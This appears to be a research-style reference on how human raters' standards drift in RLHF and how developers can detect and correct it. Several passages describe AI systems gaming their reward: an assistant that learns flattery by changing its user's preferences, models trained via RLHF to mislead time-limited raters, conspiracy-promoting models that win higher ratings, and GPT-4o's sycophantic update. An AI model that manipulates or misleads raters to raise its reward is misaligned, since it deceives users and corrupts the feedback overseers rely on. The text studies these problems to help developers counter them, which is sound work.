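Sometimes researchers change the criteria deliberately. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF. When labellers judged outputs for training, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore win a comparison in the training data and fail the evaluation, even though both labellers followed their instructions. Anyone who pooled the two sets of labels without knowing this would see what looks like labellers changing their minds.

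A developer can also change the category without changing its definition. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. Swapping the questions in a redesign of the labelling page could therefore look like a seven-point change in how much hate speech a model produces.

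### Finding a redefinition and repairing the labels

Developers often judge annotators by how well they agree with colleagues. Agreement can't reveal a redefinition that they share. Suppose two annotators call an output harmful when its severity exceeds their thresholds, c₁ and c₂. They disagree only about outputs that fall between the two. If both thresholds drop by d, the gap is

(c₁ − d) − (c₂ − d) = c₁ − c₂,

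so the range of severity they disagree about is exactly as wide as before. The annotators needn't have discussed anything, because people who see the same thinning stream of violations can shift together. Someone who keeps to January's definition will then disagree with everyone else on borderline outputs, and the developer may retrain or dismiss the only annotator who hasn't changed.

Detecting this therefore requires comparing labels across time. The simplest safeguard is to number each version of the guidelines and the labelling page, and to store the number with every label. When a new version is ready, the team can relabel a sample of old outputs under both versions at the same time, randomly assigning each annotator to one version. It should do this before launch, because people who have learned the new rules will find it hard to go back to the old ones. Suppose the results are as follows.

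| Labels on the same outputs | Guidelines | Called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| January | Version 1 | 20% |
| December, first group | Version 1 | 26% |
| December, second group | Version 2 | 35% |

The new guidelines account for 9 points of the 15-point rise, a change the team asked for. The other 6 points appeared under the old guidelines, so they reflect a change in the annotators or in who the annotators are. Without the middle row, the team would attribute the whole rise to its revised guidelines.

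The sample should contain many borderline outputs, since Levari's students hardly changed their verdicts on clear ones. If only one output in ten is borderline, a random sample of 200 has only about 20 of them. The team can oversample borderline outputs and weight the results back to the true mix. It should pick them by a severity score that doesn't depend on the January labels, for the same reason that exam boards shouldn't choose check scripts by their original marks. A classifier trained on January's labels could supply the score, but it might miss rare violations. When Albrecht and Spektor tested a small neural network on a mix in which one category was rare, it missed 39% of that category's items and almost none of the common category's.

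Recorded reasons help show how a category has changed. If annotators select the rule that each harmful output breaks, many labels citing "disrespectful tone", a rule they seldom used in January, suggest that the category now covers something new. If they cite the same rules for milder and milder outputs, the threshold has probably moved. But asking for reasons can itself change the criteria. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants found that explaining why an output was bad helped them work out what they wanted. A team that wants comparable labels should therefore collect reasons from the first day.

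If the range-frequency account applies to annotators, a team can also prevent this drift by adding archived violations to the queue to keep the mix of clear and borderline items steady. In the earlier example, clear violations fell from 20% of outputs to 2%. Restoring the old share would take 225 archived violations for every 1,000 new outputs, and the team would have to exclude them when calculating how often the current model causes harm.

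That is a lot of extra work, and it means showing people disturbing material that the model no longer produces. Levari's later result suggests an option that takes less work, which is to add a small number of very severe examples so that annotators still see the top of the severity range. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on safety annotators. A team could test this by giving the added examples to half of its annotators and comparing how the two halves label the same borderline outputs a few months later.

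## Raters changed by the system or by the work

The annotators in the previous section changed their criteria because of the mix of examples, the act of labelling or a new set of instructions. The model being rated can also change a rater's criteria. Suppose a chatbot's praise teaches its users to expect praise. Their thumbs-up ratings then train the next version to praise them more. Each rating may sincerely reflect what the user thinks at that moment, but the chatbot helped create the standard the user is applying.

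### A reward that depends on the person's state

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. The system starts in a state s, takes an action a and reaches a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a second variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state. It covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system. The reward becomes R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same action can earn different rewards from the same person at different times. The system's actions also affect which θ comes next, through the probability

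T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A system that maximizes this reward can either do what the person already values or change the person so that they are easier to please.

In an invented example, a user asks a writing assistant for feedback each week and rates it out of 10. The assistant can offer honest criticism, which the user rates 6, or empty praise, which the user rates 3. But one week of praise permanently changes the user, who from then on rates praise 9 and criticism 2. Ten weeks of criticism earn 60 points, while ten weeks of praise earn 3 + 9 × 9 = 84. The two totals are equal after two weeks, and the total for praise is higher from the third week onwards.

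Those totals use the rating the user gives at the time. A developer could instead score all ten weeks by the user's initial standard, their final standard, or a privileged standard that the developer considers correct. In the last row of the table, the privileged standard is that of a writing teacher who rates criticism 8 and praise 2.

| Standard used | Criticism | Praise | What the assistant learns | Main flaw |
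|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 84 | Praise | Changing the user can pay |
| Final | 60 | 90 | Praise | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | 60 | 30 | Criticise | The user's first preferences are locked in |
| Privileged | 80 | 20 | Criticise | Somebody has to choose the standard |

The initial standard looks safe here only because the user started out preferring criticism. If they had started out preferring praise, the assistant would keep praising them even after they came to want something better. Carroll and colleagues show that this objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, so an assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him an unhappy poet.

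The numbers can't show which standard is right. Suppose the two options were easy tunes and piano scales, and the learner disliked scales for a week before coming to love them. The table would be the same, but most people would call the change education. Choosing a standard therefore requires deciding which changes in a person are legitimate. The same question came up with the kidney choices, where no AI had caused the changes.

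Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages questionable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. One cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no system. In many cases, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans is only a partial solution. An assistant that maximized only this week's rating would choose criticism, which earns a 6 rather than a 3. But some kinds of influence raise the reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's trust later, so a longer horizon can discourage it. But when a change in the person is permanent and leads to a higher average reward than any policy that avoids it, a long enough horizon provably makes the change worthwhile for the system.

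They liken ordinary RLHF to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and the answer may have flattered them or hidden something. The comparison is convincing for a single answer but less so for changes over months. The reward model is usually fixed while developers train the policy, so the policy can't raise its score by changing the raters. Raters can still change as a side effect, and the next reward model will then be trained on labels that reflect the change. A product that optimizes one user's ratings over many conversations is closer to the writing assistant.

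### People who pick up a model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to a model and on to other people. The researchers showed 50 participants 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder than the midpoint, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

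A second group then worked with the network. On each of 300 trials, participants gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their minds. Their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that array, shifted toward "more sad". Participants gave that answer 49.9% of the time before they began working with the network, 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

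The bias did not grow when participants saw other people's answers, labelled as such, instead of the network's. It grew to about 55% by the last block both when they saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and when they saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. So the network's more consistent bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI both seem to have contributed.

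The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias. When they used random labels with the same bias, it called every array sad. Always giving the more common answer is the best strategy for a classifier that can't tell the arrays apart, because that answer is right slightly more often. A reward model can avoid this exaggeration by learning that the odds are 53 to 47. But the policy trained on it will still favour whichever kind of answer has the small lead, so the exaggeration can return at that step.

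In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points. Working with it raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking annotators whether a model has affected their judgment may therefore miss much of the effect.

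These experiments followed bias from people to a model and back to people only once, so they don't show that it would keep growing if a second network learned from the second group. Participants also saw the AI's verdicts, whereas most annotators judge a model's answers without seeing an AI's verdict on them. The closest parallel is annotation software that suggests a label. Asking annotators for their own label first would not protect them enough, since Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first and their judgments still changed. A team could measure the effect by withholding suggestions from a random half of its annotators and comparing how the two halves label the same anchor items.

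### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A chatbot can affect its users without showing them a verdict. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of talking to the same kind of chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector to make five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to warm and keen to form a relationship. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the five versions. Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after each conversation of 5 to 10 minutes.

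The researchers tested whether "liking" an AI and "wanting" it could diverge, as they can in addiction. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

In the first session, people on average found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than steadily growing attachment.

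The figures for individuals are less striking than they seem. The researchers found that 23.0% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. But wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show both by chance, which is more than the 23.0% observed, so liking and wanting tended to move together in most people. The random assignment provides better evidence. It suggests that the warmer versions produced one extra person with this profile for every 23 who used them.

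A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and returned a month later. At the end of each study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds that they did were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so this difference may have other causes.

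For someone training a model, the warm version's shrinking lead is the most useful result. Developers often collect preferences after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing, so a model trained on those ratings would be warmer than the same people would choose a month later. The warm and cold versions scored about the same on helpfulness, and the gap between them stayed stable, so the lead did not shrink simply because people became careless with the slider.

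It is harder to say whether the falling ratings are a response shift. If a joke is less engaging the twentieth time, the user's experience has changed and the lower rating is correct. If the user enjoys the conversations just as much but now expects more from them, the user's standard has risen, which is a response shift. The trial can't separate the two because every conversation was new. Having users of different versions rate the same saved conversations at the start and end of the trial could help.

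The results also point to a more realistic version of the writing assistant's incentive. A company that rewards a chatbot for return visits is measuring something closer to wanting than to liking, so it could record success with users who enjoy the product less each week. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health from a month of using the warmer versions, which makes return visits an even poorer guide to whether the chatbot helps people.

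### Covert persuasion and open argument

A month of conversation can change how people feel about a chatbot, but a chatbot can't necessarily change their other views covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

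| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert result is strong evidence against occasional slanted remarks steering people's opinions over a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about the effects in Kirk's trial, where the chatbot was warm in every conversation and the outcome was how people felt about it. Political opinions also differ from rating standards, since a person may keep the same view on taxes while coming to expect longer or more flattering answers.

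Velez and colleagues argue that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. Their point applies less to paid annotators, whose job is to read whatever the model writes. The effect of an open argument may also partly last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left.

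### Misled raters and changed raters

In the first section's rating model, a rater who approves a wrong answer because the system argued well for it has misjudged a feature. They think the answer scores 8 for accuracy when it scores 3, but their weights and threshold are the same as before. A rater whose standard has moved sees the answer correctly but values it differently. Carroll and colleagues' θ includes both beliefs and preferences, so a system has the same incentive to exploit either one. More time, better tools or an expert's help can help a misled rater, but they will not return a changed rater to the old standard.

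*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues (2025), is about the first problem. After RLHF, their models were better at convincing people with limited time that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. This shows that training can exploit raters' mistakes, but not that anyone's idea of a good answer changed.

Misleading people can even earn better ratings than informing them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued either for or against the theory. People rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and afterwards reported greater trust in AI. Training on those ratings would reward models for promoting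 conspiracy theories.

Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, as one would expect if people had been misled. An annotation team could run the same check by pointing out the factual mistake and asking for a new rating. A misled rater should lower the score. A rater who accepts the correction but keeps the score probably gives accuracy little weight, and comparing that rating with an earlier one would show whether this is new.

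In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably flattering, and withdrew it within days. People sometimes cite this as an example of drifting standards. OpenAI itself attributed the flattery to a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

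This account shows that a developer can make a model more flattering, without any change in the raters, by giving more weight to ratings that already lean towards flattery. OpenAI did say that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. That fits the fading appeal of warmth in Kirk's trial, but OpenAI did not report having the same users rate the same answers at different dates. The episode is therefore evidence that the objective changed, but it doesn't indicate whether the raters' standards did.

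Flattery might still change users after they are exposed to it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI increased people's trust, preference and dependence. To test whether flattery changes people's standards, researchers would need to have one group use a flattering chatbot and another use a plain one for some weeks, then ask both groups to rate the same saved answers.

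### Distressing work and shared preferences

The work itself may also change raters, whichever model wrote the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that lasting strain on raters could introduce a bias into a reward model that more data would not remove. They suggest that people who spend their days reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from safety labelling that the same people do at other times.

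A simple calculation shows how a small shift could grow. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating of two answers. If the choice would otherwise be even, the overall share rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the validating answer a lead of ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12. After ideal policy training with a penalty coefficient β, the odds of producing that answer rather than the other rise by a factor of

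e^(0.12 / β).

With β at 0.1, the factor is 3.3. The values for β, the shares and the shifts are all illustrative, and nobody has measured the shares or shifts in real annotators.

Averaging doesn't remove the shift, even when every rater works alone. If most raters have the shift, testing the reward model on new labels from the same people won't reveal it either. Shared conditions cause a different problem by making the data less informative than data from the same number of independent raters. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This comes from the usual formula for clustered surveys, which divides the 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9.

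Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit looks for traces of the shift in finished models. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each for trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between offering support and refusing for safety. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from each model. Software measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how many validating sentences it has for each sentence of advice. If strained raters shaped the model, these features should be strongest on prompts about distress. A model that developers had made warmer in general should also show them on neutral prompts.

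The paper reports no data, since the audit is a proposal and the pilot study is still planned. The pilot would compare three stages in the training of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available language model, to check whether the measurements are reliable. The paper acknowledges that the pilot could not test the main hypothesis, partly because GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons used for preference training. Those labels therefore did not come from human raters under strain, although GPT-4o might pass on preferences from its own training.

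A positive audit would also be hard to interpret. Annotation guidelines can reasonably ask for more sympathy when a user is grieving than when they want a recipe, and a model trained by relaxed annotators who followed them would show the predicted pattern too. The most direct test is whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. Only developers and their contractors have the records needed to check this.

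A developer with those records could learn more from how it schedules annotators' work than from auditing the finished model. Some annotators already have to review distressing material, so the developer could randomly assign the week each of them does it and give everyone the same blind anchor comparisons before, during and after. If annotators favor validating responses more during those weeks and return to their earlier choices after a rest, strain is the likely cause, and the developer could give those labels less weight. If the shift persists, the annotators may have learned something about what people in distress need. The developer should then ask them, and ideally a clinician, before treating the change as bias.

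## Training on labels of different ages

A developer that finds its raters have changed must decide what to do with their labels. Replacing years of judgments may cost too much, so the easy option is to pool all the labels and train as if one unchanging person had supplied them. The harm this does depends on what changed. The two examples below were written for this reference and use invented numbers. Correcting the labels by a single number fixes the problem in the first example but not in the second.

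### A worse answer that looks better

In the first section's rating model, an annotator accepts an answer with probability σ(q − c), where q is the answer's quality and c is the annotator's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 in January, when the annotators judge answer A, and has risen to 1 by December, when they judge answer B, a better answer to the same prompt. They also judge a saved reference answer in both months.

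| Answer | Quality | Month | Threshold | Accepted | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | January | 0 | 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | December | 1 | 62% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reference | 0.5 | January | 0 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference | 0.5 | December | 1 | 38% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The log-odds of an acceptance rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)), invert σ and recover q − c. A reward model trained on these labels without their dates will score A half a point above B, although B is half a point better.

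The reference answer is an anchor item, so the change of −1 in its log-odds measures how far the threshold has moved. Adding the missing point back to the December labels puts B ahead again. For a whole dataset, a developer can fit

log-odds of acceptance = r(x) − cₜ,

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and cₜ is a separate threshold for each month, with January's set to 0. Statisticians call the cₜ terms period effects. The developer then trains the policy on r(x) alone. The correction that used other models' frozen pairs in Chatbot Arena follows the same logic.

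The developer can tell a stricter threshold from a change in quality only by using the reference answers, and needs more than a handful of labels on them. In this example, the estimated shift must exceed 0.5 to put B back ahead of A. With 100 independent labels on reference answers in each month, the 95% interval around the estimate is about ±0.57, so the correction could still leave the order wrong. With 400 labels a month, the interval narrows to ±0.29.

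The order is wrong only because the better answer came later. If annotators had judged both answers in both months, A would average 62% and B 72%. But newer models usually write the newer answers, so a reward model that ignores dates may learn to penalize whatever distinguishes the newer models' writing.

### An indifference that nobody held

Suppose annotators compare two answers, one more accurate and the other warmer. Early on, they prefer the accurate answer 73% of the time. Later they care more about warmth and prefer the accurate answer only 27% of the time. With equal numbers of early and late labels, the pooled rate is 50%, so the reward model gives both answers the same score, even though neither the early nor the late annotators were indifferent. Because the rewards are equal, policy training also leaves the relative odds of the two answers as they were in the initial language model.

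Subtracting a constant can't repair this. A constant subtracted from every late reward cancels in the difference between the two answers' rewards. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds of every late comparison also fails, as a second pair shows. Suppose the accurate answer in the first pair leads by 1 point on accuracy and trails by 1 on warmth, while one answer in the second pair leads by 1 point on both.

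| Pair | Early weights (accuracy 2, warmth 1) | Late weights (accuracy 1, warmth 2) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate against warm | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Better on both against worse on both | +3 | +3 | 0 |

The first pair needs a two-point correction and the second needs none. A pooled model would give both features a weight of 1.5, which is correct for the second pair but misrepresents everyone's judgments of the first.

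The balance also depends on when the developer bought the labels. If 80% of the labels are early, the pooled rate is 64%, and the model learns a weak form of the old preference.

### Giving older labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to labels whose meaning changes with time. They begin with a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on the date:

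P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)).

The labels come from steps 1 to T − 1, where a step could be a day or a week, and the goal is a model that suits people's preferences at the present step, T. Son and colleagues fit only the present reward, rather than estimating the reward at every past step, and give older labels less weight.

In ordinary DPO, the language model's own probabilities supply the reward. If π(a) is the probability that the model now gives to answer a, and π₀(a) is the probability it gave before training, the reward for a is β × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)), plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. Here β is the same penalty coefficient as in RLHF. If h is the reward for the chosen answer minus the reward for the rejected one, non-stationary DPO minimizes

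the sum over all labels of −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1, and setting γ to 1 would give ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps, so a label 50 steps older than the newest has a weight of about 0.08.

Discounting improves the result in the second example. The following calculation assumes 100 steps with the same number of labels at each step and a true current rate of 27%.

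| When the preference reversed | Learned rate, equal weights | Learned rate, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| After step 50 | 50% | 30% |
| After step 80 | 64% | 43% |

Even after the late change, the discounted model favours the answer that people now prefer, although more weakly than they do.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the method can do. They assume a variation budget, B, which caps the total distance that the ideal model's parameters travel over the whole period. The parameters may use up the budget in one jump or in many small steps. Regret is the expected reward, by present preferences, that the trained policy loses compared with the best available policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret is at most

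d × √B / n^(1/4),

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. Four times as much drift doubles this limit, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Methods that assume fixed preferences have a limit that halves with four times as many.

The proof sets γ to 1 − √(B / (dT)), so faster drift means a lower γ and a steeper discount. It covers only policies that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and it requires labels from every step and a known B. A developer rarely knows B, but the exact value of γ may not matter much. In a small synthetic test where B is about 3.1, the formula gives a γ of about 0.94, and accuracy stayed above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

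### Tests with simulated drift

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Son and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of unseen pairs that the trained model ranked in the same order as the newest preferences.

In the first experiment, the labels shifted over 100 steps from one country's public opinion to another's. They followed survey answers from the United States for the first third of the steps and answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third, with a blend of the two in between. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the step number to each prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, made little difference.

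In the second experiment, the researchers switched between two published reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, at step 51, 66 or 81. They also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. In the third experiment, labels followed a helpfulness score at first and a safety score later. The two scores often favour different answers to a question such as how to rob a store.

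Ordinary DPO did worst when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, because it learned the old preference from the larger part of the data. In those conditions the gap between the methods reached about 20 percentage points. The methods did equally well when preferences didn't drift.

The researchers also compared discounting with a sliding window, which keeps recent labels at full weight and drops the rest. In the synthetic test, the best window was 33 steps, about the time since preferences had settled. A longer window included conflicting labels, and a window of 10 steps slowed training. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting and reached the same accuracy in fewer training steps.

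### When the newest label is wrong

The drift in these experiments came from researchers switching or blending sources, not from people changing their minds. The researchers then tested against the newest source, so giving recent labels more weight was bound to help once the drift was strong enough. A fairer test would include cases where the later labels were worse. If annotators moved from 73% to 27% because a month of distressing work had worn them down, discounting older labels would take the learned rate from 50% to 30%, further from the judgment the developer wants.

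Son and colleagues mention that the method could target a different date by discounting labels from before and after it. A developer could then train for the months just before the distressing work began. But the formula doesn't determine which date to choose.

In the helpfulness and safety test, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, using a rule that gives about 0.77 for a sudden change at step 80. The rule requires knowing when the change happened, and anyone who knows that can consider more direct corrections. The other two language-model experiments used a fixed γ of 0.95, so their results are a better guide to ordinary use.

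Discounting also wastes labels if preferences haven't changed. At γ = 0.95, 100 steps of labels carry about as much statistical information as 39 equally weighted steps. This loss did no measurable harm in the test without drift, which had 10,000 training pairs, but it could matter more for a rare topic. If a developer collected 100 labels about medication doses and none in the 80 steps since, those 100 labels would together count for less than two new ones.

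Discounting doesn't fix the first example either. All of answer A's labels date from January, so they all lose the same weight and A's acceptance rate stays at 73%. B's stays at 62%, so A still looks better even though it is the worse answer. Discounting might shift the scores a little in a reward model that shares what it learns across answers, but it doesn't estimate how far the threshold moved.

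### Following one rater at a time

Period effects and discounting treat everyone who gave a label in the same month alike. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) track an individual expert instead. Their system either classifies each case or passes it to a human expert. A recurrent neural network carries information from one case to the next, and the system receives feedback on whether the expert was right on the cases it passed on. When it predicts that the expert will do badly, it classifies more cases itself.

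Such changes can be large even among careful workers. In a public image-labelling dataset, the researchers found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. When they simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three annotators in that dataset, tracking each expert's accuracy over time made the system 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points more accurate than a version that ignored time. With the three annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

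Most of the improvement came from learning how experts' accuracy usually changes during a session. Withholding all feedback about whether the expert was correct reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, adding up to 0.58 points in a test with a temporary drop in accuracy. A developer who wants to account for fatigue might therefore get most of the benefit by recording how long each person has been working.

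The method requires a true label that doesn't change. A picture of a ship still shows a ship at the end of a shift, so the system can count mistakes. An annotator who starts to prefer answers with sources hasn't become less accurate, but a tracker that used January's verdicts as the truth would count this considered change as an error. Mou and colleagues' approach is good for factual checks. Tracking someone's standards instead requires an estimate of severity or priorities, like the severity that exam researchers estimate for each marker.

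### Forgetting only what has changed

People may also change some of their preferences and keep the rest. A user who once wanted short answers may now want long ones but still be just as strict about facts. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue in *PEARL* that discounting all older feedback in such cases forces a system to relearn preferences that are still valid.

PEARL chooses one of several chatbot responses for a user and sees a rating only for the response it chose. For each candidate, it calculates

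predicted rating + constant × recent error for this user × uncertainty about this response,

and picks the highest total. The uncertainty is small for responses whose features resemble those it has already tested. In similar systems it can only shrink as ratings accumulate, so a confident system may keep making the same mistake after a user changes.

PEARL raises its uncertainty again when a rating differs from its prediction by more than the user's running average error. The increase applies to the rated combination of features and is proportional to the square of the difference. Its uncertainty about other combinations stays the same. If a user starts to prefer long answers, PEARL should therefore try different lengths again without also experimenting with formality.

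The researchers tested PEARL on the PRISM ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. After initial training, they inverted half of the users' ratings, so that each person's favourite responses became their least favourite.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Sliding windows of three sizes | 0.544 to 0.560 |
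| Random choice | 0.542 |

Selective forgetting added 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. When no preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the simple rule of choosing the highest prediction scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence for the idea behind the method. Inverting someone's ratings reverses all their tastes at once, so the test changed some users completely when it should have changed a few of each user's preferences. The scores in the table also come from the tenth pass through the same interactions. On the first pass, PEARL led the simple rule by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. It trailed by 1.3 points when a quarter of users changed, and led by 4.7 when three-quarters did. A real user gives each rating once, so the first pass is closer to what would happen in a product.

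Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also do not address how PEARL would handle recalibration. If a user becomes stricter about everything, their ratings will be lower than PEARL predicts, whichever response it picks. PEARL would then start exploring in many directions, even though the user's favourites have not changed.

### Retraining in rounds

Developers often run RLHF in rounds, with fresh labels each time. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model. In each round, the model wrote new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators and chose one answer from each pair.

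Researchers compared three ways to train the next reward model: on the latest round's labels, on the labels from every round, or on a mixed sample as large as one round. Using every label worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained, meaning the policy's predicted reward could still rise more than its score from the gold model.

The gold model never changed, so an old label was exactly as valid as a new one, and by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large. Wolf and colleagues therefore show the value of more data when preferences are fixed, which doesn't conflict with the case for discounting old labels when preferences change. They didn't test whether repeated rounds would keep up with annotators whose preferences change.

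A developer has to weigh the extra data against the risk that it is out of date. For a single comparison, the trade-off has a simple form, which is again this reference's own calculation. Suppose there are m old labels and n new ones, and the true preference rate has changed by δ. Pooling gives a smaller average squared error than using the new labels alone if

δ < √(v × (1/n + 1/m)),

where v is the variance of one label, at most 0.25. The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new rates. With 100 labels from each period, pooling helps if the rate has changed by less than about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 from each, the limit is 0.7 points. A developer with few labels should usually tolerate some drift, while one with many can afford to discard old ones.

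*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a compromise. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, in effect a sliding window. Recent batches also contain answers closer to what the current model writes. That is a good reason to favour them even if annotators' standards haven't changed, so Meta's choice is not evidence of drift.

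A model can lose skills when it is trained only on recent material, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama 2*. They repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. At first, they took these answers only from the previous version of the model, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. They then brought back the best answers from all earlier versions and report that this fixed the problem, though they give no figures. They had discarded model outputs rather than human labels, but dropping all the old labels on a rare skill could plausibly do similar damage.

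### Closer answers or changed raters in Llama 2

The same project shows that drift can be hard to recognise in labels from successive rounds. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The last three batches supplied 45% of the total, so even weighting every comparison equally favoured recent judgments.

Touvron and colleagues had annotators write a prompt, choose the better of two responses, and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Their plot of the ratings by batch shows that the share in the last category rose over time and the share of stronger preferences fell. They call the increase dramatic but give no percentages in the text. They attribute it to improved models, because annotators find it harder to choose between two equally good responses.

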